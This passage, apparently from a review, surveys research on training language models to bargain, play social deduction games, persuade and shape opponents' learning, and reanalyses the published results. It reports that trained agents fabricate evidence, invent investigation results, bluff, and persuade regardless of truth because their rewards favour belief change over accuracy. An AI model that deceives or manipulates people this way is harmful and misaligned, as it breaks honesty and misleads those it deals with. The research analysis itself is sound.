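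The buyer's private reasoning is also uncertain evidence of whether it reads its opponent. Before its last offer, it wrote that 30 dollars was well above the seller's cost. This was true, but the buyer could not see the cost. It may have inferred something from the seller's replies. It may also have learned from hundreds of products how far costs tend to lie below list prices, which would help it against any seller without having to read the opponent.

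### Familiar and unfamiliar sellers

On the test products, the trained buyer's reward was 0.766, compared with 0.013 for the untrained buyer and 0.402 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues then replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not trained against. In the table, "share" means the part of the available gains that the buyer kept in completed deals.

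| Buyer | Training seller: reward | Deals | Share | GPT-5.4 seller: reward | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0.54 |
| Untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.24 | −0.274 | 60.5% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.44 | 0.182 | 91.4% | 0.20 |

The published shares against the GPT-5.4 seller are misleading, so they are recalculated here. Liu, Chen and colleagues define the share over completed deals only, but they list the trained buyer's share as 0.408, the same as its reward. If 0.408 were the share per completed deal, failed deals would lower the reward to about 0.31. Their appendix also gives the rate at which each buyer broke its budget, and in most rows the reward is almost exactly the share minus that rate. For GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, for example, the share is 0.161, the rate is 0.016 and the reward is 0.146. This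 relationship holds only if the share already counts failed deals as 0. Dividing by the deal rate gives the share per completed deal, which is $0.408/0.75 = 0.54$ for the trained buyer and $0.182/0.914 = 0.20$ for GPT-5.4.

Against the training seller, most of the improvement came from better prices. If the deal rate had risen to 92% but the share had stayed at 0.24, the reward could not have exceeded 0.22. By contrast, GPT-3.5's points per deal hardly changed.

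The results against GPT-5.4 are good evidence that the buyer learned more than the quirks of one seller. GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller for every buyer, and the trained buyer kept 53% of its earlier reward, slightly more than the GPT-5.4 buyer's 45%. But the trained buyer's deal rate fell by 17 percentage points, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's barely changed. The trained buyer had probably learned how hard it could push its training partner, and it more often pushed the new seller too far.

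### Hostile sellers

Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested the buyer against sellers that begged, insulted it or refused nearly every offer. Each was the training seller with a short paragraph added to its instructions, so these tests changed the seller's manner more than they changed the opponent. Two of the rewards for GPT-5.4 differ between the main results and the appendix, so the table gives the appendix figures, with those from the main results in brackets.

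| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begging | 0.695 | 76.6% | 0.380 | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73.2% | 0.227 (0.126) | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40.0% | 0.026 (−0.001) | 6.6% |

The trained buyer did best in every case, whichever figures are right. Against the unyielding seller, its most useful skill was reaching a deal at all.

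The results with the begging seller don't support Liu, Chen and colleagues' explanation that general-purpose models lose money out of misplaced empathy. GPT-5.4 got worse prices than the trained buyer from both the neutral and the begging seller. Its reward was 0.402 with the neutral seller and 0.380 with the begging one, a difference about as large as the statistical error. The trained buyer's reward fell by more, from 0.766 to 0.695.

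### Training that produces worse prices

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model a tougher bargainer. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to act as either buyer or seller. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 held with itself, then trained with GRPO against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1.

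Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced their deal rate. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate but undid part of the increase in share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a losing deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues used a reward that gives 0 for walking away and −1 for accepting a losing deal. The two experiments also differ in the models, the opponent and the starting point, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward caused the difference in results.

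Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed opponent to keep the rewards stationary and to prevent two learning agents from settling into degenerate play, but they recommend training against a more diverse set of opponents in future work.

The researchers also held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models without special training for the task. OpenAI's o3 kept the largest share of the gains as both buyer and seller, and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, then conceded enough to close. Extreme openings followed by concessions therefore work against several language models, which may help explain why the trained buyer's similar tactics carried over to GPT-5.4. The results still depended on the opponent, as o3 kept 88% of the gains when selling to Gemini-2.5-Flash and 68% when selling to itself.

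### A seller who must find the best buyer

In July 2026, several of the same researchers trained a model to sell instead of buy. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the seller has one item and three possible buyers. It can send seven messages in total and at most three to any buyer, so it can't bargain fully with all of them. Each buyer sees only its own conversation. The buyers are frozen copies of the buyer from the April experiment, which is a harder opponent than an ordinary model.

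The budgets always fall into three ranges: 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. The program assigns the ranges to the buyers at random and makes every buyer open at 25–30% of the list price, so that the seller can't infer the budgets from the first bids. The seller's reward is its share of the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1.

One test item is a stroller organiser with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The untrained seller talked to one of the three buyers and sold for $19, a reward of 0.015. The trained seller demanded the list price from all three buyers. One raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted for a reward of 0.85.

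The seller learned in three stages. In the first 12 training steps, it stopped offering to sell below cost. From then until about step 30, it closed more deals, but its prices were near cost and it did not favour the richest buyer. After that, its prices and its success in finding the richest buyer rose together. On the test products it earned 0.580, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning, the best of the untrained models. It made 99.5% of its sales to the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers on average but sold to the richest 38.2% of the time.

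The researchers describe this as probing for hidden budgets, but the much simpler rule of holding out for more than 80% of the list price would produce the same result. The richest buyer can always pay the list price and the others can never pay more than 80% of it, so a seller following this rule can sell only to the richest buyer, even if it never estimates anyone's budget.

A second test removed this regularity. It had five buyers, nine messages, budgets from 40% to 115% of the list price, and opening bids that the buyers could choose freely. The buyers came from three different points in the April training run, so they were still closely related to the training opponents.

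| Seller | Reward | Share of the gap between cost and list price | Deals | Sales to the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.540 | 0.77 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1, extended reasoning | 0.400 | 0.42 | 95.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.1, no extended reasoning | 0.241 | 0.26 | 91.8% | 69.1% |

The trained seller still earned the most because it got much better prices, but its advantage in finding the richest buyer nearly disappeared. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning found that buyer almost as often while contacting only 1.1 buyers on average, apparently because the richest buyer now made the highest opening bid in 63.7% of cases.

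The missing deals also fit the simpler explanation. Each buyer has an 80% chance of being unable to pay the list price, so in about a third of these markets ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) none of the five buyers can pay it. A seller that had learned to insist on prices near the list price would lose many of those sales. The trained seller accepted lower prices many times, so it wasn't following a rigid rule, but neither test shows that it estimated individual budgets.

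### What the frozen counterpart hides

The counterparts in these experiments respond during a negotiation but never learn from one negotiation to the next. The buyer in the April experiment could open at 10 dollars thousands of times without the seller discovering that such buyers usually pay more. The July experiment goes one step further, since its seller trained against that buyer, but no one then retrained the buyer against the new seller. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* leaves learning on both sides to future work and raises the possibility of endless cycles of extreme openings. (Other researchers have trained both sides at once in games about splitting goods.)

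Because a filter blocks sales below cost, the April experiment can't show how often its trained buyer would push an unprotected seller into a loss. Hard bargaining can make a language model break its own limits in this way. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of the cases where no price could benefit both sides.

The reward also doesn't penalize the buyer for reducing the seller's profit, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the seller makes no profit. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the GPT-5.4 buyer kept 18% of the gains available on each product and left the seller about 73%. The trained buyer kept 41% and left about 34%. The buyer's share rose by 23 percentage points while the seller's fell by about 39, and the difference of about 16 points was lost to failed deals.

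Finally, each negotiation is a single sale between strangers. A buyer who haggles to the last dollar, or bluffs about a final offer, never meets the same seller again or acquires a reputation. Neither experiment tested its model on people. The agents from 2017 did negotiate with people, who knew nothing of their past behaviour, and they still lost deals within a single conversation because they were stubborn.

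## Experiments that reward prediction and influence

A buyer rewarded only for the money it saves may learn to predict sellers, or it may learn habits that work on most of them. Some researchers therefore build opponent modelling into the training signal. The table starts with the ordinary method, which leaves prediction to emerge without a direct reward, and then lists the main ways to build it in.

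| Approach | What training favours | What the trainer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | Winning | Who won |
| Prediction reward | Correct answers about hidden facts | The hidden facts |
| Influence reward | Changes in what others believe or do | Those beliefs or actions, and which changes are wanted |
| Look-ahead term | Moves that still pay after the other player's next update | The other player's parameters and reward |

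Most of the experiments use social deduction games, in which a majority tries to find a few secret enemies by talking. In Werewolf, the werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the survivors discuss and vote someone out. In Avalon, players vote on which team to send on each mission, and hidden evil players try to sabotage the missions.

### Learning from wins and losses alone

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first tried the ordinary method on six games. They trained one player with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while frozen language models controlled the other players. In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In Werewolf, it peaked at 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a short version with a single vote, it ended close to where it began.

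They blame the credit-assignment problem, since a good accusation can occur in a losing game. Sampling error may also have contributed. Several averages, such as 0.88, 0.38, 0.75 and 0.50, are multiples of one eighth after rounding, so each may come from only eight games, which would give it a standard error of about 0.18.

In the game Avalon, rewarding only the final result was enough to train a model to play the Assassin. Merlin knows who the evil players are, and if the good side completes its missions, the evil Assassin can still win by naming Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues kept the learner in the Assassin's role, its reward rose steadily, which did not happen in the three other roles they tried. The Assassin also learned to say little before its final guess. Since that guess often decides the game, rewarding the win comes close to rewarding a correct prediction. But frozen models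 played every Merlin, so the Assassin may have learned only to recognize how those models play the role.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent Space Policy Optimization*, make the final result easier to learn from by reducing the number of choices. Their method, Latent Space Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B plays 1,000 games of seven-player Werewolf against itself and writes three different candidate statements at each turn of discussion.
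2. A clustering program sorts each role's statements by meaning into two or three groups, such as statements that conceal the speaker's role. It adds one group in each later round.
3. An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation solves a simplified game in which players choose a group instead of exact words.
4. Fine-tuning makes the model prefer candidates from the groups that the solution favours.

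The algorithm keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each group $a$ would have done than the strategy in use at the time:

$$R_t(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \big(v_k(a) - \bar{v}_k\big).$$

$\bar{v}_k$ is the payoff of the strategy at step $k$, and $v_k(a)$ is the payoff from choosing $a$ instead, with everything else unchanged. The algorithm chooses groups with high positive regret more often. Xu and colleagues write that fine-tuning favors statements with lower regret, which would teach the opposite. This is probably an error in the description, since the agents improved.

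A win is worth 300 points and a loss −300. Smaller rewards include 20 points for a villager who votes for a werewolf and −20 for one who votes for an innocent player, so the training requires the true roles. Players get no reward for naming everyone's role, but the village side's accuracy at this rose from 60% to 73% over three rounds. The village side's win rate against the final version's werewolves rose from 18% to 27%. The werewolves learned to invent results of secret investigations and to defend each other.

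Xu and colleagues also tested their final agent and four others by having each play against the final agent. They report an overall win rate of 50% for the final agent, which had to average 50% because it was playing itself, and 47% for the next best. The other four all won less than half their games against the final agent, but the smallest gap, 3 points, is well within the reported error of about 10 points.

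### Rewarding correct predictions

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) rewards prediction directly in a text game based on Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. A player who finds a body can start a discussion, in which everyone speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing their tasks. All players are copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

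Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, and records the probability it gives to each player. If $q$ is the true imposter and $\tau^i_t$ is everything crewmate $i$ has observed, the listening loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{L}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau^i_t).$$

A crewmate who assigns the actual imposter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one who assigns 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. This is supervised learning because the program supplies the right answer instead of scoring the model's answer.

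This training alone raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 62%. When Sarkar and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on game results to a model that had already learned to listen, the model soon went back to voting for every player with equal probability.

Zhang and colleagues call this skill social reading and train it with GRPO. At selected points, the model states its beliefs $b_{i,t}$ about hidden roles, and the program compares them with the truth $z_t$:

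$$R_{\text{read}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(i,t)\in\mathcal{E}} m(b_{i,t}, z_t).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of these points, and $m$ is the score for each answer. When the answer is a list of suspected werewolves, $m$ is the F1 score, which is high only if the list contains most of the werewolves and few innocent players. The table gives accuracy early and late in training.

| Model | Avalon, early | Avalon, late | Werewolf, early | Werewolf, late |
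|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

A model can earn some of this reward without working out anyone's role. In the usual five-player game of Avalon, three players are good, so a model that calls everyone good is right 60% of the time. A fifth model, DeepSeek-7B, had a similar problem in early runs, when it misjudged more good players as it found more evil ones. Zhang and colleagues describe their published DeepSeek curve for Avalon as a placeholder.

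The stronger evidence is that accuracy improved more when the model had more information. In Werewolf, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. A fixed guess about the roles could not produce that pattern. But elimination could explain part of it, because werewolves don't kill each other, so each night's victim must be innocent.

Both prediction rewards need the true roles, which are always available in a simulator. Outside a simulator, a trainer could use facts that become known later, such as the lowest price a seller eventually accepted, but many intentions are never revealed. A model may also predict correctly without using the prediction when it acts, so separate diagnostic tests are needed to check whether it does.

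### Rewarding influence

Sarkar and colleagues also reward crewmates for speaking usefully. Let $B_t$ be the total probability that the living crewmates $C_t$ give to the true imposter. A speaker's reward is the change in this total since the previous survey, at time $t'$:

$$B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k_t), \qquad r^{\mathrm{S}}_t = B_t - B_{t'}.$$

If a message moves three crewmates from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the reward is 0.7. As written, the sum includes the speaker's own belief, so a crewmate also earns something by becoming more certain itself. The complete loss is

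$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{L}} L_{\mathrm{L}} - \lambda_{\mathrm{S}} \sum_t \gamma^t r^{\mathrm{S}}_t,$$

where $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ covers the game's own rewards and a penalty for drifting away from natural language. Imposters train with the speaking reward reversed.

Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as those trained by reinforcement learning on game rewards alone. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen. The speaking reward added relatively little, perhaps because the models already tended to share their suspicions and crewmates who had learned to listen could use them. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% against imposters that kept retraining to beat them.

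Trained crewmates accused players by name and cited evidence, such as a player leaving the room where the body lay. They often made the evidence up. The reward encourages this because it measures whether beliefs move towards the true imposter, so a false statement that has this effect scores as high as a true one. Imposters learned to accuse someone else in the same style.

In some runs, the crewmates learned to win without discussion. They all stayed silent and voted out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the imposter knew the trick or a teammate didn't. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate frozen.

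Computing the speaking reward requires knowing the true imposter and the probabilities inside the other crewmates' models. A trainer can't read such probabilities from people. Asking people for their opinion after every message would be slow and might change their answers.

Rewards based on votes avoid that difficulty. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf is not voted out. The Minion chose an innocent target and earned reward when others voted for that target and not for the werewolf. The share of votes for the target rose by 28.7 percentage points with DeepSeek-7B, 11.8 with Qwen2.5-7B and between 2 and 6 with three other models. However, the Minion could earn reward by choosing someone the group already suspected.

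Their Avalon task measures influence better. The other players voted on a proposed team before and after hearing the learner's message. By the end of training, the final vote went the intended way 10.6 to 21.3 percentage points more often, and more individual votes moved in that direction. The reward depended on the final vote as well as on the change between votes, so the learner still earned reward when the others would have voted that way without its message.

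### Training a whole side

Influence without accurate reading can do harm. When Zhang and colleagues merely prompted untrained models to plan their influence in Werewolf, Qwen3-4B's win rate on the village side fell from 21% to 12%. Prompting it to track hidden roles as well raised the win rate to 34%. They then trained both skills together in complete games, with one model playing every member of a side against frozen opponents. The reward was

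$$R = \lambda_{\text{read}} R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}} R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}} R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_{\text{fmt}} P_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_{\text{leak}} P_{\text{leak}}.$$

$R_{\text{inf}}$ measures whether other players' later decisions change as the speaker intended. The penalties apply to invalid output and revealing secret information. $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards useful events, such as voting out an enemy.

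The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The reward doesn't include the win rate, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as an independent test. But the village wins Werewolf by voting out all the werewolves, and $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards each of those votes. Learning the output format probably helped too, because the reading score in six-player Werewolf started near 0.05, which is below chance.

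The trained village side also played 100 games against each of nine models that had not been its immediate training opponent, and won between 72% (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B) of them. It had therefore learned more than the habits of one set of werewolves. But every villager was a copy of the same trained model. Copies can develop private conventions, as the silent crewmates did, and villagers outnumber the werewolves, so they can win votes by voting together. A test with unfamiliar teammates would show how much of the skill depends on playing with copies.

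Blinded raters gave the trained model's games 2.52 out of 5 for overall value and the untrained model's games 1.43. Zhang and colleagues describe all 178 ratings as human, but one of their checks excludes games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, to avoid overlap between opponent and evaluator. This suggests that a language model supplied many of the ratings.

### Giving predictions to a persuader

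Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, reward influence and supply the predictions separately. A model with 3 billion parameters argues for a claim $Q$, and after each exchange a second model, the persuadee, rates its agreement from 0 to 4. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the program asks about both and combines the ratings:

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}.$$

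If agreement changes from $S$ to $S'$, the persuader's main reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} (S'-S)/(1-S) & \text{if } S' \ge S,\\ (S'-S)/S & \text{if } S' < S.\end{cases}$$

Moving the persuadee from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.33, while moving it from 0.75 to 1 earns the full 1.

Before arguing, the persuader lists three objections to the claim. A small separate network, trained on the persuadee's answers, predicts how strongly the persuadee believes each objection. The program then adds the objections and predictions to the persuader's prompt. The persuader gets no reward for correct predictions, so it benefits only if it learns to use the added text to argue better.

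The table gives the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, over three sets of topics. The persuaders trained only against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Persuader | Persuadee | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
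| Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The predictions clearly helped against the training persuadee. When Han and colleagues removed the objections and predictions from the trained Qwen persuader's prompt, its score fell from 19.2 to 14.5. A version trained with the objections alone scored 11.9. One given the persuadee's true attitudes scored 19.4, hardly more than the 19.2 with predicted attitudes. Against unfamiliar persuadees, ToMAP's advantage over plain reinforcement learning was smaller or absent in three of four cases. In the fourth, the Qwen persuader against Phi-4, the advantage was not smaller, but ToMAP did little better than no training.

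Human readers' judgments matched the persuadee's stated attitude in 78 of 100 conversations, so the stated attitudes broadly reflect what the persuadee wrote. This doesn't show that the same arguments would convince people. The reward depends on agreement, not truth, so any wording that makes this persuadee agree is rewarded. Under plain reinforcement learning, the persuader increasingly repeated itself, despite a penalty for repetition.

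### Looking ahead to the other player's update

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, take into account that the other player is learning too, an aim shared by Advantage Alignment and ShapeLLM, two methods for games of partly shared interests. In Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), let $O^1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $O^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be the two players' training objectives. Suppose player 2 is about to improve its parameters by $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} O^2$. If this step is small, player 1's objective becomes approximately

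$$O^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx O^1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} O^1)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2} O^2.$$

Player 1 follows the gradient of this expression with respect to $\theta_1$. To save computation, FoPO treats $\nabla_{\theta_2} O^1$ as a constant, which leaves

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} O^1 + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} O^2)\, \nabla_{\theta_2} O^1.$$

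The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, the mixed derivative measures how player 1's policy affects what player 2 learns, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} O^1$ measures how much player 1 gains or loses when player 2's policy changes.

Wang and colleagues approximate the second part from a single message and the reply to it. Let $\rho^1$ and $\rho^2$ be the ratios of the new to the old probabilities of the message and the reply, and $A^1$ and $A^2$ their advantages. Setting $O^1 = \rho^1\rho^2A^1$ and $O^2 = \rho^1\rho^2A^2$ and taking $\rho^2 = 1$, the second part multiplies out to

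$$\eta\, \rho^1 A^1 A^2\, \lVert \nabla \rho^2 \rVert^2\, \nabla \rho^1.$$

The ordinary update for the message is $A^1 \nabla\rho^1$, which lies along the same line as the look-ahead term, so the look-ahead term only changes the size of a message's update unless it is large enough to reverse it. The update grows when the reply has a positive advantage and shrinks when the reply has a negative one. In a zero-sum game, the two advantages usually have opposite signs, so the model learns less from its winning messages and more from its losing ones, without ever having to predict the reply.

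FoPO's competitive task is Adversarial Taboo, the word game that SPAG used. Its cooperative task, Cooperative RSA, gives a speaker and a listener the same list of objects. The speaker has one of them in mind and reveals one feature per turn. In one example, the target is a dry, blue, smooth circle, and the speaker says "circle". Three objects are circles, but only one of them is rough. A sensible speaker would have described that one as "rough", so the listener can rule it out. The fewer turns the players need, the higher their shared reward. If the target has four features and the best players would need two turns, finishing in three earns $((4-3)/(4-2))^2 = 0.25$.

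FoPO did better than PPO in both games but took 3 to 3.5 times as long to train. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on seven other multi-player games from the γ-Bench benchmark. For comparison, they trained other models on 20 Questions and Guess My City, where one player asks questions to identify an object or a city and doesn't need to anticipate a strategic opponent.

| Training games | Model | PPO | FoPO |
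|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo and RSA | Llama-3-8B | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Taboo and RSA | Qwen3-14B | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| 20 Questions | Llama-3-8B | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| 20 Questions | Qwen3-14B | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Guess My City | Llama-3-8B | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Guess My City | Qwen3-14B | 56.5 | 58.9 |

With Llama-3-8B, FoPO's advantage over PPO was largest after training on the strategic games, as we would expect if FoPO taught foresight. With Qwen3-14B, the advantage was just as large after training on the question games, so it may have come from the changed update sizes. The total effect of training on Qwen3-14B is also smaller than it appears, because Wang and colleagues give the untrained model an average of 51.5, but its seven published scores average 57.7.

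The look-ahead term requires the other player's reward and the gradient of its policy, which can't be computed without the policy's parameters. A trainer has the reward and the parameters in self-play, where the two players share one network. The trainer has neither for a human opponent, and would not have the parameters of a closed commercial model.

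## Experiments in games of partly shared interests

The sellers in the price-bargaining experiments were frozen, but a partner that is also learning can become greedy in response to greed, and both players then earn less. Piche and colleagues studied this problem with language models in three social dilemmas, each lasting ten rounds.

### The three games

In each round of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Piche and colleagues called the actions A and B and never named the game, to keep the models from recalling its well-known strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

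In the item-splitting game, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both players see all the values. The whole pile is worth the same to both, but they always value at least one type differently. Each player claims a number of items of each type. If there are $q$ items of a type and the claims are $p_a$ and $p_b$, player $a$ receives

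$$q_a = \frac{q\,p_a}{\max(q,\; p_a + p_b)}.$$

If the players' claims add up to more than $q$, the game scales them down in proportion. A player never gets fewer items by claiming more, whatever the other player does. But if both claim everything, each gets half the items of each type and averages 82.5 points a round. Both would average 127.5 if they left each item to whoever valued it more and evenly split the items they valued equally.

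Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, ten coins, but adds conversation and private information. Each player secretly receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. A player holding rock doesn't know whether the partner holds paper or scissors, so the players need to talk. Each sends one message, and then both claim coins under the same rule as before. The program reveals the hands and claims before the next round, which exposes any lies.

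If the player with the winning hand takes all the coins, it earns 100 points and the other earns nothing. Each player holds the winning hand equally often in the long run, so both average 50. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. A player with the losing hand who claims all ten coins gains 5 points, while its partner loses 50.

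### Ordinary training leads to greed

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO and self-play, rewarding each player only for its own points. Models from every family became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated some of the time at first, then moved gradually towards constant defection. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play.

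In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. This makes sense, since messages don't affect the payoffs once both players claim everything.

The policy gradient explains the drift, because each update improves a player's return against its partner's current policy. Over ten rounds, greed lowers a player's return only if the partner later responds with greed. While partners don't do this reliably, claiming more raises the player's return, so training makes greedy claims more likely. Once both players are greedy, neither gains by becoming generous alone. In theory, players also have a reason to defect if they know which round is last, because nobody can punish them afterwards. This is probably not the main cause here, as Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length.

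### Changing the reward

The simplest remedy is to reward each player with the sum of both players' points. In Trust-and-Split, this produced agents that cooperated almost perfectly with each other and averaged 49.9 points. But they had learned to be generous to everyone, so against greedy agents they averaged only 17.5 points, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. A cooperator that claimed all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand would still average 25 against a player who always claimed everything, so the trained cooperators must have claimed too little even when the coins were worth more to them.

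Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, keep the player's own payoff $u$ and subtract penalties:

$$r = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x.$$

Here $e$ measures how much a set of hostile opponents gains from the agent, $c$ how readily the agent colludes with a willing partner, and $x$ the harm to total welfare or to others. The researchers trained two models with about 4 billion parameters each and report that, by their own measure, the method made them safer than the original models in four of five games.

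It is unclear how the penalties could have caused this. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a penalty that is the same for every attempt in the group cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues recognise the problem and say they measure exploitation separately for each attempt. But their published algorithm computes one penalty for each training opponent and subtracts it from all the attempts, so it would still cancel out. In a preliminary test on the prisoner's dilemma, their measure of exploitation fell only from about 0.33 to 0.312.

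### LOLA

Opponent shaping addresses the cause more directly, because it accounts for the partner's learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first well-known method. LOLA uses the same form of look-ahead as FoPO, in which a player improves the return it expects after the partner's next update. If player 1 tends to copy its partner's last move, the partner gets a higher return by cooperating, so that update makes the partner more cooperative.

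Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA on policies with only five parameters, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA learners, which usually played something close to tit-for-tat, averaged −1.06.

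LOLA is impractical for large models. Its update contains a mixed derivative with one entry for every pair of parameters, one from each player. Two models of 7 billion parameters each would give about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. A program can avoid writing them all out, but *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) points out that estimates of such derivatives are usually noisy and make learning unstable. It also objects that LOLA looks only a step or so ahead and assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA.

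The method also needs the partner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from the partner's behaviour in a game where two players, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins. Each player loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to the true parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins regardless of colour.

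### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a partner without these derivatives. They assume the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q^2(s,b))$, where $Q^2$ is its expected return from that action. A larger $\beta$ means the partner favours its best action more strongly.

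Suppose player 2 does something that turns out well for player 1. Player 1 cannot edit player 2's policy to make the action more frequent, but it can make the action more valuable to player 2 by treating player 2 well afterwards. Player 1's later generosity should therefore get some credit for making the helpful action more likely. If the action turned out badly for player 1, treating player 2 badly afterwards should likewise get some credit for making the action less likely.

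When these credits are added up over all earlier steps, player 1's advantage at step $t$ becomes

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k.$$

The first term, $A^1_t$, is the ordinary advantage. The sum measures how well the game has gone for player 1 so far, with more weight on recent steps. $A^2_t$ is player 2's advantage at the current step. In training, $\beta$ is a setting for the weight of the extra term, and with $\beta = 0$ the method is ordinary policy-gradient training.

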